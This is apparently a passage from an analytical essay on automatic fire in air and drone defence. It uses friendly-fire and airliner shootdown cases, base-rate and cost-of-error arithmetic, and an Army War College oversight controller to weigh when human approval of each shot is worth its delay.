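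The same thing can happen over weeks. The UAE intercepted about 175 drones a day in the first five days of the war. It engaged about 40 a day for the rest of March, based on the totals that Janes (2026) reported at the end of the month. In early June, an Iranian attack on Kuwait and Bahrain consisted of seven ballistic missiles, according to CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East. Settings that made sense on the first day would have been far too permissive by then, because fewer missiles were coming and more airliners were probably flying. If settings expire after a short time, somebody has to notice the change.

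### Gun turrets and interceptor drones

Armies are moving towards automation because drones attack in numbers that crews cannot handle and cost too little to justify using expensive missiles against them. In 2025 United24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, presented Sky Sentinel, a machine-gun turret that uses AI to find, track and shoot at drones. It reported that a prototype had brought down several Shahed drones. The turret's promoters stressed how little the crew has to do, which leaves open whether a soldier approves each burst or only has a veto.

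A gun turret is one of the better candidates for automatic fire because its range is short. It can hit a drone only within about a mile, so no programming error or hostile code could make it hit an airliner at cruising height. But it could still hit a helicopter landing nearby, and bullets that miss their target may land in a street.

Interceptor drones allow a different safeguard because they fly more slowly than missiles. A pilot watching through the camera may see the target up close and turn the drone away. The pilot decides late in the engagement, with better evidence than a radar symbol. Software that takes over the final approach would reduce the skill a pilot needs and let one person manage several interceptors. But that person, like the ship's supervisor, would then have to judge several targets in the last few seconds.

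### US counter-drone guidance in autumn 2026

In the United States, the pressure has been to give permission faster. A December 2025 policy gave base commanders wider discretion to act against drones, including beyond the fence line. The *Fact Sheet* on the policy from the Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now also known, says the department "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria". It also counts unauthorised surveillance as a threat, so a drone may be treated as a threat without attacking anything.

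Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed this with a memo dated 28 September 2026, which tells officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). If an official hasn't acted within 30 days, the unit that made the request must notify Hegseth's office, and officials who refuse a request must give written reasons to the joint counter-drone task force (*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026)). Hegseth issued a corrected version on 5 November. It has officials record each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction", and the corrections mostly concern which lawyers handle the reviews (Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

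The memo covers approvals to buy, connect and deploy equipment. Published accounts of it mention no rule about when a weapon may fire automatically, but one provision could still affect this. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A gun that passed its review when a person approved each shot becomes much more dangerous to friendly aircraft in automatic mode, even though its parts are the same. The department should state explicitly that switching to automatic mode is a material change. Officials who refuse permission must also explain the danger of doing nothing, which makes refusal harder. The process relies on the safety review to identify the risk of hitting the wrong aircraft.

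A separate agreement among five departments, announced on 9 November, gives civil aviation more protection. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it considers the precautions inadequate. Hegseth said in the announcement that the military had shown on the southern border that lasers can work safely alongside civil aviation. But Briefly's *Defending the Homeland*, a summary of an article in the Cipher Brief, describes a test there, at Fort Bliss, that nobody had coordinated with the FAA. Border officials used a laser to shoot down suspected smugglers' drones that turned out to be metallic party balloons. The mistake did no great harm, but the operators made it with plenty of time and no mass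 attack to distract them.

### An airliner in the middle of a drone raid

Suppose a military base lies near a civil airport. Dozens of drones are approaching, and a commander has ordered automatic fire within the limits in the table of controls. An airliner carrying 180 people enters the defended area.

An airliner cruising at 10,000 metres and 240 metres a second is outside both the height and the speed bounds. The battery won't fire at it automatically, even if the software labels it a drone, as long as the radar measures its height and speed correctly.

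An airliner coming in to land is in much more danger. At a height of 600 metres and a speed of 80 metres a second, it satisfies both bounds, so its safety depends on the class label. Its speed also lies between those of a propeller drone and a jet drone. An airliner gives a far larger radar echo than a drone, so the software should normally tell them apart. But if a drone passes close to the airliner, the software may confuse the two tracks and attach the drone's hostile label to the airliner.

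The protected corridor covers this case. If attackers send a few of their drones down the approach path, a person has to approve each shot there, but the supervisor then has perhaps three tracks to check instead of thirty.

If a pilot sees explosions near the runway, abandons the landing and turns out of the corridor, a fixed corridor no longer protects the aircraft. The defence needs a protected zone that moves with the aircraft, using its transponder and air traffic control data, and is wide enough that an interceptor aimed at a nearby drone won't hit the airliner. Attackers could put civil transponders on their drones to get the same protection, so a false reply should only send the drone to a human for checking, never exempt it from fire.

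This zone can let drones through. An airliner flying at 80 metres a second takes about two minutes to cross ten kilometres, long enough for a supervisor to check 15 targets. If a drone enters the zone every 30 seconds, the supervisor can easily check them all. If one enters every four seconds, about 31 arrive during the crossing, and the battery holds its fire on the 16 that the supervisor has no time to check. A general cease-fire would protect the airliner just as well but would also let drones through everywhere else, so it makes sense only if the crew knows that an airliner is nearby but not where it is.

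Keeping airliners away altogether would be safer than any of these rules. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, which is one reason its experience may make automatic drone defence look safer than it would be elsewhere. The FAA can restrict American airspace, but a closure ordered when the raid begins doesn't remove aircraft already in the air, and those short of fuel still have to land. They may still be landing after the last drone has gone, and if nobody has switched off automatic mode by then, they will be the only objects in the sky that fit the limits for automatic fire.

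## Identifying the target

Detection shows only that something is there, and identification comes afterwards. A crew may know an aircraft's position to within a few metres and have no idea whose it is. Even a correct identification leaves open what the pilot intends, since an enemy fighter may be attacking, patrolling or heading home. Intent hardly matters for a missile, which somebody has already launched at something, but it matters a great deal for a piloted aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* quotes a former fighter pilot who said that flying with the transponder off is no basis for an attack unless the aircraft also shows hostile intent. U.S. Army doctrine is less strict, because it lists a missing friendly code among the grounds for declaring an aircraft hostile. (Who ordered an attack is a separate question again.)

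### The evidence and how it fails

A friendly aircraft can go unidentified because of a fault in its transponder or in the defender's equipment. In 2003 the transponder of a British Tornado jet failed to identify it as friendly before an American Patriot battery shot it down, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. The defender's equipment may also fail to send the query, fail to display the reply, or attach the reply to the wrong track. The friendly jet then looks the same on the defender's console as an enemy that never replied.

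Flight path and speed make a ballistic missile easy to recognise, but they are much poorer evidence for telling a cruise missile from a jet. Both can fly at 250 metres a second, and a jet returning to an aircraft carrier flies low towards the ships, much as an attacking missile would. If a crew sets up a mobile radar with the wrong compass bearing, an aircraft leaving the area can also appear to be approaching it.

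The radar echo carries some information about the target. A large aircraft usually reflects more than a missile, but the echo's strength varies enormously with the viewing angle, and a fighter seen nose-on may look small. Some radars can also recognise the flicker that an engine's spinning blades add to the echo, but the beam has to reach the blades and stay on the target long enough, which is difficult when the radar is tracking dozens of others.

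Shared tracks can identify an aircraft when the sharing works. American ships and jets use a data link called Link 16, over which each aircraft reports its own position and identity. If the link fails, the ship can still track the aircraft by radar but no longer receives its identity, so an aircraft known to be friendly can become unidentified mid-flight. Sharing can also spread one ship's misidentification to all the others.

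Visual identification can also fail. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots misidentified two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters by eye over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, cites the case as one of several such errors.

### Why most hostile labels can be wrong

Suppose a classifier gives the label "hostile" to 99% of hostile objects and wrongly gives it to 1% of everything else. On a quiet day, 1,000 objects cross the defended area and one of them is hostile. The classifier will almost certainly catch that one, but it will also label about ten harmless aircraft as hostile, so roughly ten of its eleven hostile labels are wrong. The chance that an object labelled hostile really is hostile equals

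P = s·h / (s·h + f·(1 − h))

h is the share of objects that are hostile, s is the share of hostile objects that the classifier labels correctly, and f is the share of other objects that it mislabels as hostile. When h is tiny, even a small f produces more false hostile labels than true ones. The table applies the formula to four situations, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Hostile objects | Other objects | f | Correct hostile labels | Wrong hostile labels | Share correct |
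|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 1 | 999 | 1% | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Raid | 100 | 20 | 1% | 99 | 0.2 | 99.8% |
| Raid, equipment failing | 100 | 20 | 10% | 99 | 2 | 98% |
| After the raid, equipment failing | 1 | 19 | 10% | 1 | 1.9 | 34% |

In a raid, nearly every hostile label is correct because nearly everything in the sky is hostile. But a friendly pilot's risk depends on f, the rate at which the classifier labels friendly aircraft hostile. When failing equipment raises f to 10%, the classifier mislabels two of the 20 friendly aircraft, where before it would probably have mislabeled none. A crew that judges the classifier by its overall results would hardly notice, because the share of correct labels falls only from 99.8% to 98%.

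The risk of firing on friendly jets is highest when they are returning after the drones have gone. About two in three hostile labels are then wrong, but the crew has just watched the software label a hundred targets correctly. This is another reason to go back to requiring human approval before firing as soon as a raid pauses, provided the people giving approval realise that a hostile label is now less likely to be correct.

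A stricter classifier would make fewer false labels but miss more attackers. If cutting f to 0.1% lowers s to 90%, nearly half the hostile labels on the quiet day are correct instead of 9%, but in the raid ten of the 100 attackers are not labelled hostile. The best setting therefore depends on what is in the sky, so if a commander fixes it for the whole night, it will be wrong for part of that time.

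A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent. Suppose the battery also requires a hostile result from a second, equally accurate sensor. On the quiet day, the share of hostile labels that are correct rises from 9% to about 91%, because both tests wrongly label only one harmless object in 10,000 as hostile. If both tests use the same faulty track, the second adds almost nothing.

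### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser carried the Aegis combat system and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the U.S. Navy's inquiry, could compare the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded. The recording showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civil transponder code, but several of the crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

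An operator saw a real military code and mistakenly linked it to the airliner. The inquiry concluded that the operator had probably left the IFF equipment reading replies from the distance of the airport, and so picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The mistaken reports that the airliner was descending are harder to explain. The consoles showed altitude only as a number, without indicating whether it was rising or falling, so a busy sailor had to remember the last number and compare. The computers had also changed the airliner's track number, and the old number may have passed to a distant Navy aircraft that was descending. The inquiry put most weight on stress and on people unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected.

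Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible F-14 and deciding to fire. That was enough time to ask for a new altitude reading, and one officer warned that the aircraft might be commercial. The crew sent most of its radio warnings on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor. Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, had decided that the aircraft was no threat, but he later wrote that he had not thought to push for a new identification.

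### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

The second airliner was a Boeing 737 that left Tehran for Kyiv on the morning of 8 January 2020. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. A Revolutionary Guards crew with a Tor, a Russian-made short-range system mounted on a vehicle, fired two missiles at the airliner about half a minute apart. All 176 people on board died.

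According to Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the crew had moved the vehicle and not realigned its radar properly, which left every bearing wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing north-west, away from the airport, but on the operator's screen it appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator took it for a hostile target. Iranian commanders said the operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile.

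A misaligned radar shows objects in the wrong direction, but their distance, height and speed are still correct. The operator could still have seen that the object was more than a thousand metres above the ground and climbing, which is unusual for a cruise missile near its target. Other airliners had left the same airport that morning, so a departing airliner was a likely explanation for almost any object in that area.

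The rules required the operator to get approval from a coordination centre before firing, but the Tor could fire without it. The investigation found that the operator reported the target, that the message never reached the centre, and that the operator fired anyway. A lock on the launcher would have enforced the rule, but it would also have stopped the battery from firing whenever its radio failed. The surest way to prevent the disaster was for Iran's authorities to close the airspace to airliners before putting air defences on high alert, but they left it open.

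### USS Gettysburg

The Navy's inquiry into the USS Gettysburg is the best public record of a recent identification failure, although the Navy redacted much of it. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. Air Force Times reports that the ship had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

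The Gettysburg directed air defence for the carrier group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. Its crew had no part in planning that day's strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The captain was surprised enough by the reassignment to call superiors. Later that night, people on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

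Several sources of evidence had failed by then. Link 16 was down from about six in the evening until just after nine, and had been unreliable for weeks. The IFF equipment sometimes showed old replies, failed to show encrypted ones, or didn't match replies to the right tracks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its main radar's coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems. The crew tagged the two jets as "unknown", then identified the first as a Houthi cruise missile.

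The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system wasn't working, and this kind of mistake can make a crew greatly overestimate the chance that an object is hostile. Suppose one object in 20 near the ship is hostile, no hostile object sends a friendly reply, and 95% of friendly aircraft do. A missing reply then raises the chance that an object is hostile from 5% to 51%. If the ship can't display any replies, a missing one is no evidence either way, and the chance stays at 5%. A crew that wrongly trusted its equipment would still estimate 51%, about ten times too high, even if the rest of its reasoning was correct.

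Some people in the carrier group had better information. At 11:25, the minute of the first launch, the group's lawyer noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly forces, on what others had taken for a missile. Then somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. According to TWZ, the crew ignored or didn't hear other calls to cease fire.

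The second missile left within about a minute of the first, so only an almost immediate order could have prevented it. The third jet needed protection for longer. The published findings don't make clear why the Gettysburg didn't shoot at it too, and only luck may have kept the remaining minutes of silence from doing harm.

Investigators mainly blamed the ship's captain for deciding to fire, which they judged wrong given all the information available. They found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that the command centre team couldn't help correct this. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists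 too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the group as contributing causes.

That public summary leaves out the equipment, which seems a serious omission. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. A better-trained crew might have questioned the label, but an on-screen warning that IFF was unreliable would have given even a poorly trained crew a reason to question it.

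### The three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait at about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the crashes to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean a ground battery or a fighter. Early rumours were that a Patriot battery was responsible.

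The rumours were probably wrong. By the next day, people familiar with the incident had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The Wall Street Journal then quoted an American official who said that one F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles. The Aviationist's *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown* (2026) reports that, according to a second official, this happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. The damage fits this account. Images appear to show one F-15E without its two tail fins, and the former pilot who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine thought the crews' survival suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. An unverified video also shows an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E.

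No public finding explains the mistake. Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* on 24 September that the investigation was still open. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as losses to friendly fire but does not name a shooter or a cause.

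It is unknown what the Kuwaiti pilot's instruments showed, or whether the F-15Es had their IFF sets on. The normal procedure is to query the transponder and, if no friendly reply comes back, identify the aircraft by sight. If the video is genuine, the pilot was close enough to do that. A former F/A-18 pilot suggested to Newdick that a ground controller might have convinced the pilot that the jets were hostile, but found even that barely plausible for three jets in a row. An accidental launch could account for one. Newdick also raises the possibility of a deliberate attack, which would make this a different kind of case, but he finds it hard to believe.

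The fear of Iranian aircraft was reasonable, since a Qatari fighter shot down two that same week. Whoever gave the order or pulled the trigger, the pilot had the last chance to stop each shot, and a controller might also have been able to stop it.

Another American fighter has since gone down in the same war. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment is that "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" caused an F-16 pilot to eject near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile attacks. It isn't clear whether anything hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*).

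### Would automatic fire have done better?

The crews of the Vincennes, the Tor and the Gettysburg decided to fire, and a person probably also made the decision in the Kuwait case. Requiring human approval therefore doesn't guarantee a correct identification. These cases don't show that automatic fire would have spared the aircraft.

The Gettysburg's software would have worked from the same tracks as its crew. Because the jets were labelled as cruise missiles, automatic mode would probably have fired at both, and perhaps at the third. A misaligned Tor would have shown an object approaching Tehran whether a person or software controlled the launcher. The case for automatic fire is strongest for the Vincennes, where the recorded data were right and the crew misread them. A rule that exempted climbing aircraft would have saved the airliner, but a captain under attack from gunboats might well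 have chosen a rule to engage any unidentified aircraft that came within a set distance, which would have destroyed it. Too little is known about Kuwait to say what a machine would have done there.

These cases were also chosen because they ended badly. Nobody publishes a list of the times an operator doubted a hostile label and held fire. Houthi forces tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times in the 14 months before the Gettysburg incident, and crews must have made many correct decisions in that period. Without knowing how many wrong shots people prevented, an analyst can't tell from the accidents whether human approval reduces false engagements or by how much.

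Bode and Watts, who studied both airliner shootdowns, argue that operators need to understand the situation around them and how the system reaches its targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses. Operators must also be able to question its output. The sailors on watch aboard the Gettysburg did not know their system's weaknesses because nobody had told them which equipment was broken.

An AI supervisor could monitor the IFF equipment and the data link, stop counting a missing reply as evidence when either is faulty, and tell the crew when it does. Going back to human approval after a sensor fails does little good if the person giving approval doesn't know about the failure. On the Gettysburg, a crew that knew of the failure might have radioed the carrier to ask which jets had not yet landed.

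## How the cost of error changes the oversight needed

A crew can rarely be certain what an object is, so it has to decide how much certainty is enough, given what a mistake would do. Firing at a bird wastes ammunition, while firing at an airliner may kill 180 people, so it makes little sense to demand the same certainty in both cases.

### From jamming a drone to striking a launch site

The severity of a wrong decision depends on how much harm it does, whether anyone can undo it, and how far its effects spread. The table ranks four typical decisions from least to most severe.

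| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Can anyone undo it? | How far the effects spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming a drone | A friendly drone loses its link and may crash | Often, by switching off the jammer | Other radios and navigation receivers nearby |
| Shooting down a drone | A destroyed drone and falling debris | No, but the owner can replace the drone | The ground below |
| Shooting down a crewed aircraft | The deaths of up to several hundred people | No | Relations with the country that lost the aircraft |
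| Striking a launch site | Deaths on the ground, perhaps in a country that did not attack | No | Possibly a new or wider war |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* ranks reversibility as the most important of five criteria for automating an action in computer security, because a mistake that someone can undo does no lasting harm. The other four are the severity of the harm, the time pressure, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can influence the inputs. Jamming is relatively easy to reverse, but it can affect a wider area than a bullet. A jammer that blocks satellite navigation for several miles may affect an airliner, so a commander who lets software jam freely still has to limit the jammer's power and area.

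The severity of an error also depends on what the target might really be. Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who argued for autonomous missile defence, has said that the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. He gave an easy case, according to SecurityWeek, asking who could oppose a laser that automatically shoots down drones while soldiers sleep. Over empty ground, that is about the safest use of automatic fire. Near an airport, the same laser might hit a crewed helicopter that the software has mislabelled as a drone.

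Launch sites can be misidentified, even though many of them don't move and so may look easier to identify than aircraft. American aircraft hit the wrong building when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on how much control people should keep, describes this as an attack that should have involved little uncertainty, since the intended target was fixed and known.

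German law separates drones from crewed aircraft much as the table does. Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) reports that parliament voted in February to let the armed forces act directly against drones when civilian authorities ask for help. They may use jammers or weapons, but armed force is a last resort, according to Drones' *Federal government adopts measures to secure airspace*. A court struck down an earlier law that let the armed forces shoot down hijacked airliners.

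### How sure the defence has to be

Let p be the probability that an object is hostile, F the harm from a false engagement and M the harm from a missed attack. Firing carries an expected harm of (1 − p)·F, and holding fire carries an expected harm of p·M. Firing is therefore the less harmful choice when p·M is greater than (1 − p)·F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The table uses invented units of harm and sets M at 50.

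| What the shot hits if the object is not hostile | F | Fire when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A bird or a balloon | 1 | 0.02 |
| A friendly jet | 100 | 0.67 |
| An airliner | 10,000 | 0.995 |

The crew doesn't know which of these it would hit, so F has to be an average. Suppose 99 out of 100 harmless objects within the firing limits are birds or balloons and one is an airliner. The airliner raises the average F to about 101 and the threshold from 0.02 to 0.67.

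*Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on AI systems with deliberate limits, traces the rule to C. K. Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on when a classifier should decline to decide. Computer security teams use it too. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) counts a missed attack as ten times worse than a false alarm, so it escalates any alert with more than a 9% chance of being real. The threshold can be this low because a false alarm in this setting mostly wastes an analyst's time.

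*Removable Defects* calls the threshold an economic quantity and says a system is badly built if nobody can change the threshold when the stakes change. The stakes change often in air defence. If everyone at a base has reached a shelter, M might fall from 50 to 5, which would raise the threshold for risking a friendly jet from 0.67 to 0.95. The value of p also changes. In the earlier classifier example, 99.8% of hostile labels were correct during the raid, which is enough even with F at 10,000. With failing equipment the figure was 98%, which is too low to risk an airliner. After the raid it was 34%, which is too low to risk even a friendly jet.

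### When a human check is worth the delay

Even when automatic fire is better than holding fire, a human check may be better still. Suppose that review catches a share r of false engagements but lets through an extra share d of real attacks, because the reviewer is slow or wrongly stops a good shot. Review pays when

(1 − p)·F·r > p·M·d

With p = 0.95, F = 100, M = 50 and r = 0.5, review prevents 0.05 × 100 × 0.5 = 2.5 units of harm and causes 0.95 × 50 × d = 47.5d units, so it reduces total harm only if d is below about 5%. A supervisor with five minutes to look at a drone can probably keep d below that level. In the raid of 30 missiles, the supervisor had time to check only four, so requiring approval for each shot would have raised d far above 5%.

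If p is too low for automatic fire, the alternative to review is holding fire, and review pays when p·M·(1 − d) is greater than (1 − p)·F·(1 − r). Doctors face the same pair of cut-offs. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one probability of disease below which a doctor should withhold treatment and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without further tests. Between them, testing comes first. For air defence, with M = 50, r = 0.5 and d = 5%, the cut-offs are:

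| F | Hold fire | Ask a person | Fire automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p below 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.17 | p above 0.17 |
| 100 | p below 0.51 | 0.51 to 0.95 | p above 0.95 |
| 10,000 | p below 0.991 | 0.991 to 0.9995 | p above 0.9995 |

Delay narrows the range in which a person is useful. With F = 100 and d = 20%, the range is 0.56 to 0.83. At d = 50% it disappears, because a reviewer who stops half of the wrong shots and half of the right ones does no better than stopping shots at random.

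The same arithmetic can help in choosing between approval and a veto. Suppose a supervisor answers in time for 80% of shots, catches half of the errors among them and never stops a good shot. A veto then stops 40% of bad shots (r) and no good ones (d). Approval also holds back the unanswered shots, which raises r to 60% and d to 20%. At p = 0.95 and F = 100, the veto prevents 2 units of harm, while approval prevents 3 but causes 9.5 by holding back good shots. At F = 10,000, the veto prevents 200 units, and approval prevents about 290 after subtracting the harm it causes. If the supervisor doesn't answer, the system should fire when p is above the firing threshold and hold when it is below. A human on the loop therefore suits shots that would be justified without any supervisor, and the rest need a human in the loop.

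Waiting for more data can be worthwhile if the delay does very little harm. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) simulates alarms on oilfield equipment under 144 combinations of costs, review quality and attack frequency. Putting off the decision for six hours had the lowest expected cost in 113 of them, but this assumed that waiting itself added no cost. Deciding immediately became better once an attack did damage each hour equal to about 0.4% to 0.8% of the cost of missing it. A missile does no damage until it arrives, so waiting does almost no harm while an interceptor can still reach it, but becomes very harmful as soon as that is no longer possible.

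All of this requires measurements of r and d. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses a similar calculation to choose between a person and a machine, based on each one's rate of misses and false alarms. Armed forces have not published such rates for their air defence crews, and experiments are needed to measure how often people catch a machine's errors.

### What the formulas leave out

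A classifier's confidence score is not necessarily the probability p. *DroneShield-AI* (2026), which describes a drone detection system, reports a test in which three detectors received only background noise and correctly found no drone. The software then counted their confidence in that result as evidence of a drone, and combined the readings into a threat score of 0.68. The developers found and corrected the fault, but before the correction, a battery set to fire at any score above 0.67 would have fired at noise.

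High thresholds are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that more than 99.5% of hostile labels are correct, testers would need about 600 consecutive correct labels in conditions like those of a real attack. To show 99.95%, they would need about 6,000. Testers can therefore rarely prove that a defence meets the threshold for automatic fire when the possible mistakes are the most severe.

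The law partly resembles the formula. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), the law professor Michael Schmitt explains that American commanders must presume a person or object is protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the time available, the danger to civilians from a mistake, the danger to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Schmitt and Schauss wrote formulas for such decisions, but they warned against treating them as mechanical calculations and declined to name a threshold. They also describe a scale proposed by the scholar Geoffrey Corn, who would accept reasonable suspicion for ordinary military targets in conventional fighting but ask for something like clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets far from active hostilities.

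Pure balancing can permit shots that most people would consider wrong. If M is 500 and F is 100, the threshold falls to 0.17, and a battery may fire at an aircraft that is 80% likely to be civilian. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects that balancing ignores the moral difference between killing people and letting them die. He would forbid an intentional attack on anyone the soldier does not reasonably believe to be a combatant, however much is at stake. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a minimum level of certainty but sets it at more likely than not, the preponderance of the evidence. Above that level, it gives little weight to the difference between killing and letting die.

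A battery could follow the later article by firing at a possibly crewed target only when p exceeds both 0.5 and F/(F + M). A ship would then have to hold fire on an object with a 40% chance of being a missile, even if a hit would kill hundreds of sailors. That is a serious drawback, but without a minimum, a frightened commander can justify almost any shot by raising M. ARI wants Congress to set a different kind of minimum, a legally required level of human involvement in lethal engagements that would apply even when the calculation favoured firing.

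Some harms can't be measured on a single scale. If attackers are about to crash a hijacked airliner into a full stadium, comparing expected deaths favours shooting it down, since the passengers will probably die anyway. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision that authorised this. It ruled that the state may not kill innocent passengers, even doomed ones, to save others, because that treats them as mere objects (*Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void*, 2006). The court saw no such violation in using force against a pilotless aircraft or one carrying only the attackers, but it voided the whole provision because the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it.

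F is hard to quantify for a strike on a launch site. If a mistake might start a war, one analyst could choose 10,000 and another a million. Their thresholds would be 0.995 and 0.99995, and neither could show that the other was wrong. A person should therefore decide whether to strike, whatever the classifier's score. This applies even more strongly to nuclear retaliation.

The formulas also don't account for an enemy who can manipulate p. An attacker who knows that the battery needs 99.5% certainty near airliners can fly drones beside an airliner, or make them look a little less like drones. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) models an attacker who knows the defender's costs, and a defender who varies the alarm threshold in response. Varying the threshold makes sense for alarms, but a weapon that did so would sometimes fire at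 objects that fall below the best threshold, so it is safer to vary which tracks a person checks.

### A controller that adjusts the oversight

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff (2022) of the U.S. Army War College propose software that sets the amount of human involvement for each target. Their paper, *Expediting the targeting process responsibly using artificial intelligence*, covers artillery and other attacks on ground targets in a large war, where an army might find thousands of targets a day, more than analysts could recheck.

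The software is a fuzzy logic controller, in which a value can belong partly to two categories instead of switching abruptly from one to the other. Its two inputs are the AI's confidence that it has found a target and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. Each runs from 0 to 100 and can be low, moderate or high, so nine rules cover every combination. For example, low confidence and low tolerance call for maximum human involvement.

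In the worked example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. Four rules apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The controller scores minimum involvement as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1, and averages the results. If two rules gave moderate involvement, one minimum and one maximum, the average would be 0.5. An average below 0.25 means minimum oversight, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything between means moderate.

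Under maximum oversight, a person verifies every step. Under minimum oversight, the software by itself finds the target, chooses the weapon and checks for danger to civilians and friendly forces. Moderate oversight works the same way, except that a person must inspect the output if the AI's confidence or the risk assessment fails to meet a strict threshold.

Lowrance and colleagues always leave the final decision to fire to a person, so that someone is responsible for weighing the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement before each attack. This safeguard also makes it more acceptable to skip earlier checks. To prevent a queue, they would let several officers at different levels give approval.

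The paper reports no tests of the controller and lists experiments as future work, so it gives no evidence that the controller saves time or catches errors.

Even in theory, the design has weaknesses. A single risk-tolerance setting combines F and M, so a commander who raises it because the base is in danger also accepts more risk to civilians. Separate settings would make that choice visible. The officer who gives final approval may also rely on several earlier steps that nobody has checked. The controller would not suit defence against the fastest missiles because a person must approve every shot. Against slower threats, it could save time on earlier steps and leave more time for the final decision.

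The greatest weakness of this oversight is that it relies on the AI's own confidence to decide which cases reach a person. *Removable Defects* cites a 2016 proof that, for a system with limited abilities, the best rule for handing over a decision need not be a threshold on the system's own confidence, and concludes that a separate detector should decide when to hand over. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) tests a small, fast program trained to imitate a larger one in a video game. When the small program acted alone only if it was at least 90% confident, it handled 90.8% of situations and agreed with the larger one in 98.4% of those, compared with 96.1% of all situations. By these figures, more than a third of its disagreements came when it was confident, and none of those would have reached a person.

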